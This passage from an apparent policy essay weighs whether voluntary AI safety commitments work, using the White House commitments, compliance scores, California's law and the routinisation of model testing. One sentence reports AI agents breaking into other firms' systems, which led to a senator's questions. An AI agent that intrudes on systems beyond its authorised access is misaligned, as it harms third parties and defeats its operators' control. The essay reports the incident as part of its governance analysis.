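He finds that the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi declarations mostly lack them. The White House commitments do somewhat better, because named companies signed them and they were to apply until regulation covered the same issues. But many of the duties were vague, the commitments had no timetable, and the government set up no way to monitor them.

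The evidence from the labs only partly supports Floridi. Companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. The gap may reflect a promise losing value, though Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as a main reason for dropping its pause, and the number of other promises that had been made had little to do with that decision. The labs' frameworks did become a model for laws in California, New York and Europe, as Floridi expects of an iterative norm.

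Defenders of voluntary promises reply that outsiders need a standard for judging a company, and a promise supplies one in the company's own words. OpenAI had publicly made its Safety and Security Committee responsible for advising the board on critical safety decisions. After the company's agents broke into other firms' systems, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked when the committee learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Without that public mandate, OpenAI could more easily have replied that such matters were internal.

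Wang and colleagues could not have scored anyone without the White House text. They also cite research on an older index that rates technology companies on digital rights. That research drew on internal documents and interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners information they could use.

Floridi accepts that promises give critics something to quote, but says this isn't the same as governing. His point holds for a senator's questions, which a company can answer badly without being fined. California's fines for breaking a safety framework make promises more binding, but only those that a company chooses to leave in its framework.

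### When a norm becomes a habit

Sam Altman once told a Senate committee that it was "vital" for AI companies to test models internally and externally before release and to publish the results. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, later quoted this back to him. Altman was arguing for a norm, but labs now seldom need to argue for testing their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counts 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that labs publish about new models. An engineer preparing a launch probably runs the tests because they are a routine part of a launch, without thinking about duty or shame.

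Outside testing is less established than internal testing. Labs carried out 68% of those 519 evaluations themselves, and some outside testers received money from the developers they help to evaluate. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members carry out third-party assessments "where appropriate". In May 2026, OpenAI was still recommending ways to design sound evaluations, hoping to inform "emerging standards". By Schneiberg and Clemens's criterion, outside testing is at most a norm because people still have to explain and qualify it, while internal testing has nearly become a cognitive rule.

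A safety practice can continue after the people who started it lose enthusiasm, but it can also become a formality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported their tests for chemical and biological risks in spring 2025. The companies agreed that a lab should publish such a report, but not on what it should contain. Their reports were among the most detailed available, yet each included useful details that the others lacked.

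California now requires some of this reporting too, so a lab that publishes its test results may be obeying the law, keeping a promise or following a routine, and the document looks much the same in all three cases.
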